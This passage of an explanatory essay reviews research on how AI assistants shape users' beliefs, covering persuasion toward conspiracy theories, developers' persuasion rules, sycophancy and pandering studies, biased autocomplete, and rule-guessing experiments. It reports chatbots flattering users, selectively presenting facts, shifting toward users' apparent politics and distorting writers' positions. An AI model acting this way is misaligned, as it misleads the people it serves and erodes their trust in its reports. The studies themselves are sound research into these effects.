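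The conspiracy experiments tested only GPT-4o as a persuader, and OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the 1.6 points they would expect from a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Current models could therefore be better or worse than GPT-4o at promoting a conspiracy, depending on choices their developers made after the basic training. Whether they will try is a separate question that depends partly on the rules those developers set.

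### What developers allow

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* states that "most persuasion is permitted by request". If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, the approved answer makes the case for taxes. The assistant should also write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, although the approved answer first acknowledges the millions of deaths under his regime.

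The main restriction is on targeting. The assistant may write a speech for a candidate that is addressed to voters in general, but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts designed to stir up one age group. No user or business customer can lift this ban. OpenAI's separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and mass-produced political messages.

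Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that most persuasive power doesn't come from targeting. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, while the instruction to use facts and evidence, which the ban on targeting still allows, added 2.3. There are still good reasons to forbid exploiting someone's insecurities, because it can do harm that shifts in political opinion don't measure.

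One of OpenAI's examples resembles the conspiracy experiments. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the answer OpenAI approves is an unqualified no with an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Similarly, participants in the conspiracy experiments never saw the researchers' instructions to the model.

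The default rule against lying doesn't settle the matter either, because a business can override it with an explicit instruction. OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead others may break its usage policies, but it doesn't want the model to enforce truthfulness in what a business asks for. Under these rules, it is hard to call it a malfunction when GPT-4o argues for a conspiracy theory. Much of the protection has to come from OpenAI noticing the misuse and acting against the customer. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where the assistant should not let outside businesses make it leave out information when that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

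OpenAI last updated the document in August 2026. Its summary of the update lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could affect a request to argue for a conspiracy theory, but lists no change to the rules on persuasion.

Anthropic requires Claude to end a one-sided case with counterarguments, which put back some of what the argument omitted. This is a more direct remedy for paltering than an accuracy instruction, which only keeps false statements out, but neither group of researchers tested it. The requirement applies only in Anthropic's own apps, so a business that builds a separate product on Claude would have to add something similar itself.

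Models do not always follow such rules. OpenAI describes its document as a target and does not claim that its models meet it perfectly. In *SpecEval*'s tests, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. Both models are now well behind current ones.

### Listeners who had not chosen a side

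In all these experiments, the AI was trying to persuade the person it was talking to. Someone else had supplied the conclusion, and in the conspiracy studies the listener started out undecided. The participants were therefore more like the councillor who receives the letter on short-term rentals than the resident who asked for it. They had even less warning than the councillor, because a letter from a resident at least looks like advocacy.

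The resident knows that her letter is one-sided, which ought to make her discount it. But she also wants it to be right, and the experiments left out people with strong views about the theory they discussed. There is one hint that prior leanings matter. In all three conspiracy experiments, participants who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general were harder to argue out of their chosen theory, relative to how easily the model could argue them into it. A questionnaire about other theories measured that inclination, so the result is only a rough guide to how people respond when an AI argues for something they already believe.

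## What happens to users when an AI argues their own side

People who ask an AI to argue for a view usually hold that view already. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Chatbots agreed or disagreed with participants' existing opinions on divisive political topics, and the researchers measured whether those opinions hardened.

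In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were about it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four chatbots, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The validating chatbot was instructed to affirm the participant's perspective, and the challenging chatbot to question it and introduce other views. The unprompted chatbot discussed gun control without special instructions, and the control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

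On a scale from 0 to 100, an opinion is more extreme the further it is from 50. If a supporter moves from 80 to 83 and an opponent moves from 20 to 17, both have become three points more extreme, but their average opinion has not changed.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.7 percentage points and certainty by 4.0, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.3 points compared with the control group. These effects are smaller than the eight to ten points by which Hackenburg and colleagues' models shifted political opinions, but the two kinds of change are hard to compare. If someone starts at 80 on a 100-point scale, a chatbot that argues against them can move them by up to 80 points, while one that agrees can move them by only 20.

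Gun control has no ground truth, so neither measure shows whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. But the validating chatbot would have taken a participant's side whichever side that was. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and participants had no reason to become more certain because of it. The facts it mentioned could still count as evidence, with the same heavy discount that a councillor should apply to a letter containing three hand-picked studies. (Confidence can rise in this way even in someone who reasons well, on the account that Batista and Griffiths (2026) give in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.)

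The unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase how extreme users' views were, although the researchers had expected it to. Talking with GPT-4o about gun control apparently had that effect only when the chatbot was instructed to agree with the user. Someone who asks for the strongest case for their own view is giving much the same instruction.

Chatbots may also favour a user's side without being asked. *AI Pandering* audited ChatGPT and Grok using language models that posed as users with different politics but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's apparent politics. Since the users were simulated, the audit gives no evidence about how such conversations affect people's beliefs.

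### Separating the facts from the validation

A validating chatbot tells users they are right and gives them facts that support their view. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), separated the two. Some participants talked to a validating chatbot that gave facts, and others talked to one that affirmed their views without giving any. The challenging chatbot also had versions with and without facts.

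Rathje and colleagues found that people who talked with a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with a challenging one when the chatbots gave facts. They found no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. They conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

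The result without facts is the weaker half of this evidence. If the researchers split participants evenly between the four chatbots and a control group, each group had only about 240 people, and effects of two or three points are easy to miss in groups of that size. Detecting a gap in one comparison but not the other also doesn't show that the two gaps differ. But the conclusion fits Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, where facts and evidence also persuaded best.

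The third experiment also helps explain why two differing accounts of the challenging chatbot are compatible. According to the study's abstract, this chatbot lowered both extremity and certainty. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more cautiously that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Challenging chatbots did lower extremity overall, but in the versions without facts, whether the chatbot challenged people or agreed with them made no detectable difference.

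If users become entrenched mainly because of the facts an assistant gives them, removing flattery would not prevent it. Suppose a developer trained a model never to praise its users but still let it pick the facts that suit them. Users would probably enjoy the model less and become just as entrenched. The letter about short-term rentals, for example, gives only reasons why the resident is right and never compliments her.

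An assistant that takes the user's side could be more believable without flattery. Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people interact with an assistant that was either friendly or neutral in tone, and that either did or did not adapt its position to theirs. Adapting its position made the friendly assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust. It could make the neutral assistant seem more authentic, as Sun explains in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*. People seem to notice praise more easily than selective arguments. The experiment is better evidence about trust than about persuasion, since participants' attitudes to its topic, self-driving cars, hardly changed.

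### Why people prefer the chatbot that agrees

A chatbot that challenges people can moderate their views only if they are willing to use it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots to challenging ones and chose to interact with them instead. People viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Talking with a validating chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

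Song (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that participants trusted a chatbot less and rated its communication lower when it opposed their views. But after talking with a chatbot that reinforced their views, they expressed more agreement in a later discussion with another person. The reinforcing chatbot does not seem to have made them more combative, at least in that conversation.

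Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, an AI that agreed with participants made them more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict, less willing to repair it, and more eager to keep using the model. The agreeing answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

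One of these experiments came closer to testing accuracy than the work on gun control could. It used hypothetical dilemmas in which most people thought the user was in the wrong but GPT-4o sided with the user. Participants who read the agreeing answer rated themselves as more in the right than those who read an answer from an AI that did not flatter. The majority could be mistaken, but they were judging from outside the quarrel. Because both groups read AI answers, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better with no AI at all.

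Users can also find a chatbot too agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less willing to use it again. Existing models may already agree about as much as people like, which would give companies little reason to make them either more agreeable or more challenging.

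### Slanted advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is the best evidence against the idea that a slanted AI always makes its users more set in their views. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how much tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making each final decision, they either had no conversation, talked with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or talked with the more sycophantic version.

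The ordinary chatbot was clearly slanted. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the side the participant was leaning towards. Yet after talking to it, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the two groups to move further apart.

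Some of the decisions had a correct answer, so the experiment also measured epistemic uplift. Talking with the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on those decisions by a modest 0.12 standard deviations, though its advice was tilted towards what the participant already thought.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to people learning something useful from the advice while allowing for its usual slant. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more facts and when a larger share of its arguments opposed the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence, but it did not leave people detectably further apart than no conversation did.

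Both studies found that ordinary chatbots do not push people to extremes. Their findings differ for chatbots instructed to agree with users, and a likely reason is that the studies covered different subjects. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so they learn little from a conversation that repeats the ones they like. But few people have a settled opinion on how to divide a budget between two goods in an experiment, and a chatbot can easily tell them something they had missed.

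The resident's request differs from both kinds of advice. When 62% of the considerations favour the user, 38% still point the other way, and a one-sided case largely leaves those out. She might learn more about short-term rentals by telling an assistant which way she leans and asking for advice, even if it flatters her, than by asking for the letter.

### Persuading yourself by making the case

People can talk themselves into a position without any AI. The economists Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele showed this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) with experienced debaters at international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, so debaters could not choose the side they already believed. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an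 hour of argument with the other side and when accurate answers paid ten times as much.

The debaters ended up with slanted beliefs even though they faced opponents and independent judges. This suggests that preparing the case herself could make the resident surer of her position, even before an AI adds anything.

In a study published in Science Advances in March 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some wrote alone, and others used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one answer. For example, if a participant typed "In my view", the tool might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment.

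People who wrote with a biased AI auto-complete tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them seems to have been enough. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

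A disclaimer like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not protect people. Orchinik and Rand's warning about selective persuasion worked much better, perhaps because a reminder about mistakes gives people no reason to distrust a suggestion that is accurate but one-sided. The settings also differed, and people writing an essay may not think of themselves as listening to an argument.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions come to have this influence. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant about whether social media is good for society, and replayed each session so the writers could explain what they were doing. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions.

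In classic theories of writing, writers first search their memory for ideas about the topic and then put them into words. The assistant interrupted that search by showing a suggestion whenever a writer paused, usually for about two seconds. The writer then switched to judging whether the suggestion was acceptable. Writers often had not finished working out their own ideas by then, so they developed the suggested ones instead. They felt in full control throughout because they could always reject or edit the text.

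Topics in the assistant's suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This could be partly because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. But the interviews support the idea that the suggestions influenced which topics people wrote about, which would explain how even rejected suggestions could change their opinions.

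A writer who only has to judge the AI's next suggestion does less of the memory search that Kunda described. "Do I agree with this?" is also an easier test to pass than "What do I think, and why?" and less likely to bring a counterargument to mind. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

The resident who asks for a complete letter does even less of the work herself. She may persuade herself less than a debater does if people persuade themselves mainly by thinking up arguments. But if reading arguments is enough, as the autocomplete study suggests, she will be exposed to more and better ones. Neither study tested complete letters written on request.

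### Open questions and chosen sides

AI help can also make writing less opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in the number of essays that took neither side.

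The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most or all of their essays themselves, including 12 who would not let the model write any of the text. People with a firm opinion about money may have wanted to express it in their own words, while undecided people may have relied on the model. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the neutrality came from the AI.

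One would expect a model to be neutral when a user asks an open question and gives it no conclusion to defend. The same model that writes "it depends" when asked whether money brings happiness will argue firmly that it does if the user asks for that essay, so a study of open questions provides little evidence about what happens when users have picked a side.

Even light editing can change a position the writer has already taken. Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready. When asked only to correct the grammar, a Claude Haiku model reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

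When writers have a side, AI tends to make them sound more committed to it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then wrote a version based on the writer's rating of the proposal, a list of reasons or the full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. More than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

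When writers used AI, readers rated them 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a hundred-point scale, than when the same people wrote without it. Readers also found the AI versions much more informative. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had broadly similar effects. Across all the impressions the study measured on such scales, the distortion was about twice as large when the AI started from a bare rating or a list of reasons as when it rewrote a full paragraph. Users who give an AI only a conclusion are therefore likely to get more distortion than users who ask it to polish a draft.

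Writers near the bottom of the range gained about 18 points in how confident they sounded, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three. A councillor could once get some idea from residents' letters of which residents had doubts. With AI help, the doubtful ones sound much more like the rest, so their letters are somewhat weaker evidence of what they think.

Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI may have expressed a view they struggled to put into words, or a stronger statement of their view may have started to feel like their own. The study can't separate these explanations because it tracked readers' impressions, not changes in the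 writers' beliefs. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. The whole advantage came from paragraphs where the AI had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer. These were 2.9 points more persuasive than the writers' own, while AI paragraphs that had changed impressions little were no more persuasive. Paragraphs with large distortions may also differ in other ways. For instance, their writers' own versions may have been weaker to begin with.

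Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. Röttger and colleagues had more success generating several paragraphs and using a separate model to pick the one that would leave readers with the impression most like the one the writer's own text would leave. This cut the extremity added by the AI from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it made writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual AI text did, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

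## A rule-guessing game played with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths studied agreeable chatbots using a puzzle that, unlike a political question, has a right answer. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to work out the rule while a chatbot gives them more examples. Players don't care in advance what the rule is, so wanting a particular conclusion doesn't influence their guesses.

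The puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who also devised the card task described earlier. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he gave 29 psychology students the same three numbers and let them propose triples of their own. After each one, he told them whether it fitted his rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

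Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, and 22 got it wrong. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that her numbers fitted, and announced that each number was two more than the last. All four triples fitted both her rule and the right one. If she had tried 2-4-7, Wason would have told her that it fitted too, and she would have known her rule was wrong.

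The six successful students proposed eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and more of these triples conflicted with the ideas they had written down than agreed with them. The other 22 students proposed fewer than four, most of which agreed with their ideas.

### When testing only what fits is sensible

People check cases where they expect a yes, a habit that Klayman and Ha (1987) call the *positive test strategy* in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Klayman and Ha show that this is often the quickest way to find out that a guess is wrong, whereas Wason treated it as a failure to test at all.

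Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have an illness, and a doctor's theory picks out 10 people, of whom 6 are ill. If she examines someone the theory picks out, she has a 40% chance of finding a healthy person, which would reveal an error in the theory. If she examines someone it doesn't pick out, her chance of finding one of the four patients it missed is 4 in 990, or 0.4%. Most things people want to explain are rare, so checking the cases a theory picks out is usually the better test.

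Wason's puzzle is an exception because the obvious guesses are all narrower than the true rule, which is that the three numbers are in increasing order. A player who guesses that the numbers must go up by two can keep testing triples that fit this guess and never be told that one breaks the rule, because every such triple is also in increasing order.

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all even numbers", which should have made positive tests more useful. Under that rule, the 19-year-old's 1-3-5 would have failed and shown her that going up by two was not enough. But in their version the chatbot chooses the examples, all of which fit the hidden rule. A player who suggests "up by two" may see 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, but never 1-3-5. People who test a guess themselves may pick an example that fails even when they expect it to pass, but a source that picks only successes removes that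 possibility.

### Examples drawn from the guess

Batista and Griffiths model a player who reasons perfectly from the examples but assumes they are a fair sample. The player starts with some degree of belief in each possible rule and states one of them. An unbiased source then draws an example from the true rule, while an agreeing source draws one from the rule the player just stated.

Suppose a player thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "all even numbers" are equally likely to be the rule. The narrow rule allows far fewer triples, so it gives each of them a higher probability. If, for illustration, it makes a triple such as 8-10-12 ten times as probable as the broad rule does, one such example raises the odds to 10 to 1 for the narrow rule. A second raises them to 100 to 1, which leaves the player 99% certain of the wrong rule. A single random even triple such as 4-10-22 would have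 eliminated the narrow rule.

The player's arithmetic would be correct if the examples were random. But if the chatbot shows 8-10-12 because the player said "up by two", it would have shown the same triple under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The player ends up 99% sure because of two examples that should not have changed the odds.

It is less obvious what happens to the average belief of many players. Take 100 of them, all starting at even odds, and let 50 state each rule. With an agreeing source:

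- All 50 who state the narrow rule see a triple that goes up by two, and their belief in the narrow rule rises to 10/11, or 91%.
- Of the 50 who state the broad rule, 45 see a triple that breaks the narrow rule, and their belief in it falls to zero. The other five happen to see one that goes up by two, and they also move to 91%.

Belief in the narrow rule is now 91% for 55 players and zero for the other 45, so the average is still 50%, but each group has become much surer of the rule it stated. If an unbiased source had drawn examples from the true, broad rule for everyone, 90 players would have dropped the narrow rule after one example, and average belief in it would have fallen to about 9%.

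The result does not depend on these numbers. If players state each rule *h* as often as they believe it, an agreeing source produces each example *d* exactly as often as the players expected to see it. Their average belief in a rule afterwards is then

Σ *p*(*d*) × *p*(*h* | *d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*),

summing over all possible examples. This is the belief they started with. The true rule appears nowhere in the calculation, so the examples cannot bring the group any closer to it. Each individual still grows surer on average, because examples drawn from a rule tend to be more probable under that rule than under its rivals.

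The assumption about how often players state each rule matters. If everyone states their favourite rule instead, the average drifts towards whichever rule was most popular at the start, whether or not it is correct.

This account does not require motivated reasoning. The player in the model wants only the right answer and weighs every example correctly given what they believe. Their only mistake is about how the chatbot chose the examples.

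### What 557 players found

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. They compared five versions of the chatbot.

| What players received | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random triples of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples meant to conflict with their guess | 14.1% |
| Responses from a chatbot told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Examples meant to confirm their guess | 8.4% |
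| GPT-5.1's default responses | 5.9% |

Players who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot. Players with the unmodified chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm, and the gap was small enough that the two groups counted as equivalent in an exploratory test.

Players also rated how likely their guess was to be right. Between the first round and the third, these ratings rose by 9.5 points among players given confirming examples and by 5.4 among those using the default chatbot. They fell by 20.6 points among players given conflicting examples and by 56.8 among those given random ones. About 94% of players using the default chatbot never found the rule, so their confidence should have fallen a long way instead of rising modestly.

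It isn't clear why an unmodified model behaves like one that has orders to confirm. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may read a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or may have learned in training that people give higher ratings to agreement. Models also seem to share the human habit when they play the game themselves. In 1,200 games in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test in which language models had to discover hidden rules, the models that mostly tried examples fitting their own guess were much less likely to succeed. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gave models Wason's original task, describes an earlier test in which the best model found the rule only 26% of the time, although it could try up to 30 triples. Newer models may well do better. (A later case covers search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis.)

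More people dropped out of the random condition than any other, perhaps because its examples were frustrating. If those who left would have failed, its 29.5% success rate is too high. But even if every dropout would have failed, more than half of the people in that condition would have had to leave to lower its success rate to the next best group's 14.1%, and four fifths to lower it to the default chatbot's 5.9%. Dropout could explain part of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

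A more serious limitation is that nobody played without a chatbot. The experiment shows that the default chatbot was much less useful than random examples, but not that it left people worse off than if they had worked alone. Wason's students can't serve as a comparison group because they had a different rule and chose their own tests.

The game also differs greatly from ordinary chatbot use. Players start with no knowledge of the hidden rule, and all they can learn from a triple of numbers is whether it fits. Someone who asks a chatbot about rents or medicine knows other things that might contradict its examples, and its answers contain reasons as well as examples. Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker in political or social conversations, because people's beliefs are harder to change, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

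### Why contradiction helped less than chance

Players whose chatbot gave examples that conflicted with their guesses did not find the rule significantly more often than players who got confirming examples. With about 110 people in each group, the experiment would usually fail to detect a real difference as small as the 5.7 points observed, so the conflicting examples may have helped a little. They did make people less sure, which is an improvement when most of them are wrong. Random examples still did much better on both measures.

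A likely reason is that a counterexample chosen to defeat one guess can leave similar guesses unrefuted. If a player guesses "up by two", the triple 6-8-12 refutes that but still fits "increasing even numbers". The player adopts the new guess, and the chatbot has to find another counterexample. A random triple such as 40-6-22, drawn from the actual rule without regard to the player's guess, refutes both guesses at once, along with many others the player has not yet thought of.

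An older experiment suggests that people can solve the puzzle without trying to disprove their guesses. Klayman and Ha describe a version in which Tweney and colleagues labeled each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of telling players yes or no. Triples that fit Wason's increasing rule were DAX, and all others were MED. Players tested even fewer triples that went against their guess, yet they succeeded much more often, because they treated the labels as two rules and looked for examples of each.

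Opposing a user's view is therefore a poor substitute for gathering evidence independently of it. If the resident asks for towns where a ban on short-term rentals lowered rents, an assistant will probably find some. If she then asks for towns where a ban failed, it will probably find some of those too, and she will have learned little more than that both kinds exist. She would do better to ask for every town of a certain size that introduced a ban in a given year, so that she doesn't select towns by what happened to their rents. The assistant may be unable to supply a complete list, since people write more about striking successes and failures than about bans that made no difference.

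### Users who know the chatbot may be slanted

The player's mistake in Batista and Griffiths's model is trusting the source to be impartial. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who make this mistake and users who don't. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds and is about whether a claim is true. In each round, the user gives an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

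One version of the chatbot can report only true facts, but it sometimes picks whichever of two facts supports the user's view. If it always does so, and the user has just voiced the false view, it will report a fact supporting that view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6², the chance that at least one of the two does), compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. A trusting user who leans the wrong way therefore sees mostly evidence for the wrong side, leans further, and voices the false view more often. Some of the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood this way without hearing any false statements.

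Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to estimate by how much, were misled far less often. They could still end up 99% sure of the falsehood, and the factual chatbot misled them more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence. A user who starts at even odds and correctly accounts for every possible degree of sycophancy can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood no more than about 1% of the time, averaged over those degrees, but real people will not account for it that well.

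People may partly learn to discount slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that such advice brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it did less frequent users, which would make sense if experience teaches people how much to discount. But discounting helps people find the truth only if the advice contains some information, as their chatbot's did. If a chatbot in the number game only offers new numbers that fit the player's guess, a player who discounts its examples correctly will avoid false confidence but get no closer to the rule.

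### How the guess gets into the question

Players in the game state their guess because the experiment asks them to, but in ordinary use people often put their guess into the question without noticing. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, said what they believed about it, and wrote a search term. Those who thought the item was healthy tended to search for benefits, and those who thought it harmful tended to search for risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had been trying to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result.

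The tendency is moderate. On six topics the researchers chose, such as caffeine and crime rates, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.24, and at least two thirds of the search terms on every topic leaned neither way.

When a question does favor one side, though, the answer can shift people's opinions considerably. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups' opinions then differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The gap was only 0.29 for crime rates. A check with caffeine suggests that the search results caused the gaps, not the wording of the search. People who saw the same page of results, but believed it came from different search terms, did not differ in their beliefs. In another study, Dutch students searched for caffeine's benefits or its risks, then chose an energy drink to take home.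 Of those who had looked up benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had looked up risks.

The effect also appeared with answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. Opposite questions about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy left people about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. For example, the answer about caffeine's benefits warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Anthropic asks Claude to close a one-sided case with counterarguments, and this result is some evidence about how well this works. A short acknowledgement evidently does not cancel the slant of the question, but nobody saw the answers without it, so it may have reduced the gap.

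Searching again did not help. People who ran a second search on caffeine ended up with views at least as closely tied to their original ones as people who searched once. Asking people, before they searched, how the opposite search term might have changed their minds helped more. It roughly halved the gap in views between those who looked up benefits and those who looked up risks, from 1.7 points to 0.9 on a seven-point scale.

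Leung and Urminsky were more hopeful about changing the tool. They built two chatbots to answer people's own questions about how age affects mental ability. One gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave an answer of the same length that covered pros and cons from several perspectives. Users of the broader chatbot had a more favourable view of ageing minds afterwards, 3.98 compared with 3.40, and rated its answers just as useful and relevant. The study had no correct score for that belief, so the broader answers could have moved people towards the truth or past it. A balanced answer depends less on the user's guess than a narrow one does, but it is still not a random sample of the evidence, and it can give two sides equal space when most of the evidence favours one.

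## Lawsuits written with AI by people without lawyers

Someone who asks a chatbot for one side of a question has to look for the other side themselves, but in a lawsuit an opponent usually presents it. Each party presents the facts and law that favour it and attacks the other's case, and a judge or jury with no stake in the result decides. Courts can accept one-sided cases because the judge or jury is supposed to hear both sides before deciding.

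Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe two justifications for the legal principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Today lawyers mostly defend it as fairness to the people whose rights are at stake. The classical principle also reflected the view that a judge who hears everyone is more likely to get the answer right. This second justification resembles Mercier and Sperber's argument about groups, and both are weak when one side argues much better than the other.

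A *self-represented litigant* is someone who takes part in a lawsuit without a lawyer ("pro se" in US courts). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that such litigants do worse than people with lawyers, even in the same courts and types of case. Judges try to compensate by reading their filings charitably and overlooking technical defects. Self-represented litigants can now also ask a chatbot for the strongest version of a claim, in legal language, at almost no cost.

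### What the rules let a litigant leave out

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure puts some limits on partisanship in US federal courts. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. They also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation, and it is not meant to harass anyone or cause delay. The rule binds self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, although judges can allow for a lack of legal training when deciding what inquiry was reasonable.

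Only lawyers have a duty to tell the court about law that goes against their side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer who knows of a binding statute or ruling directly against the client must tell the court about it if the other side has not. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer unhelpful facts. But at a hearing that the other side does not attend, a lawyer must tell the judge every important fact they know, including those that hurt the client, because no opponent is there to present them.

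Rule 11 and lawyers' duty to disclose unfavorable rulings do little to check a complaint that a chatbot drafted for someone with no legal training. Rule 11 makes that person responsible for the arguments, but they may not know which ones are frivolous. If the chatbot left out a ruling that defeats the claim, the litigant probably doesn't know about it, and would have no specific duty to disclose it anyway. The opposing lawyer will probably find the ruling, so the omission may not mislead the court. But it can still mislead the litigant, who will already have paid the $405 federal filing fee and started a lawsuit.

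### More people suing on their own

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For about two decades, self-represented litigants accounted for roughly 11% of cases. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They accounted for 41,490 cases in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

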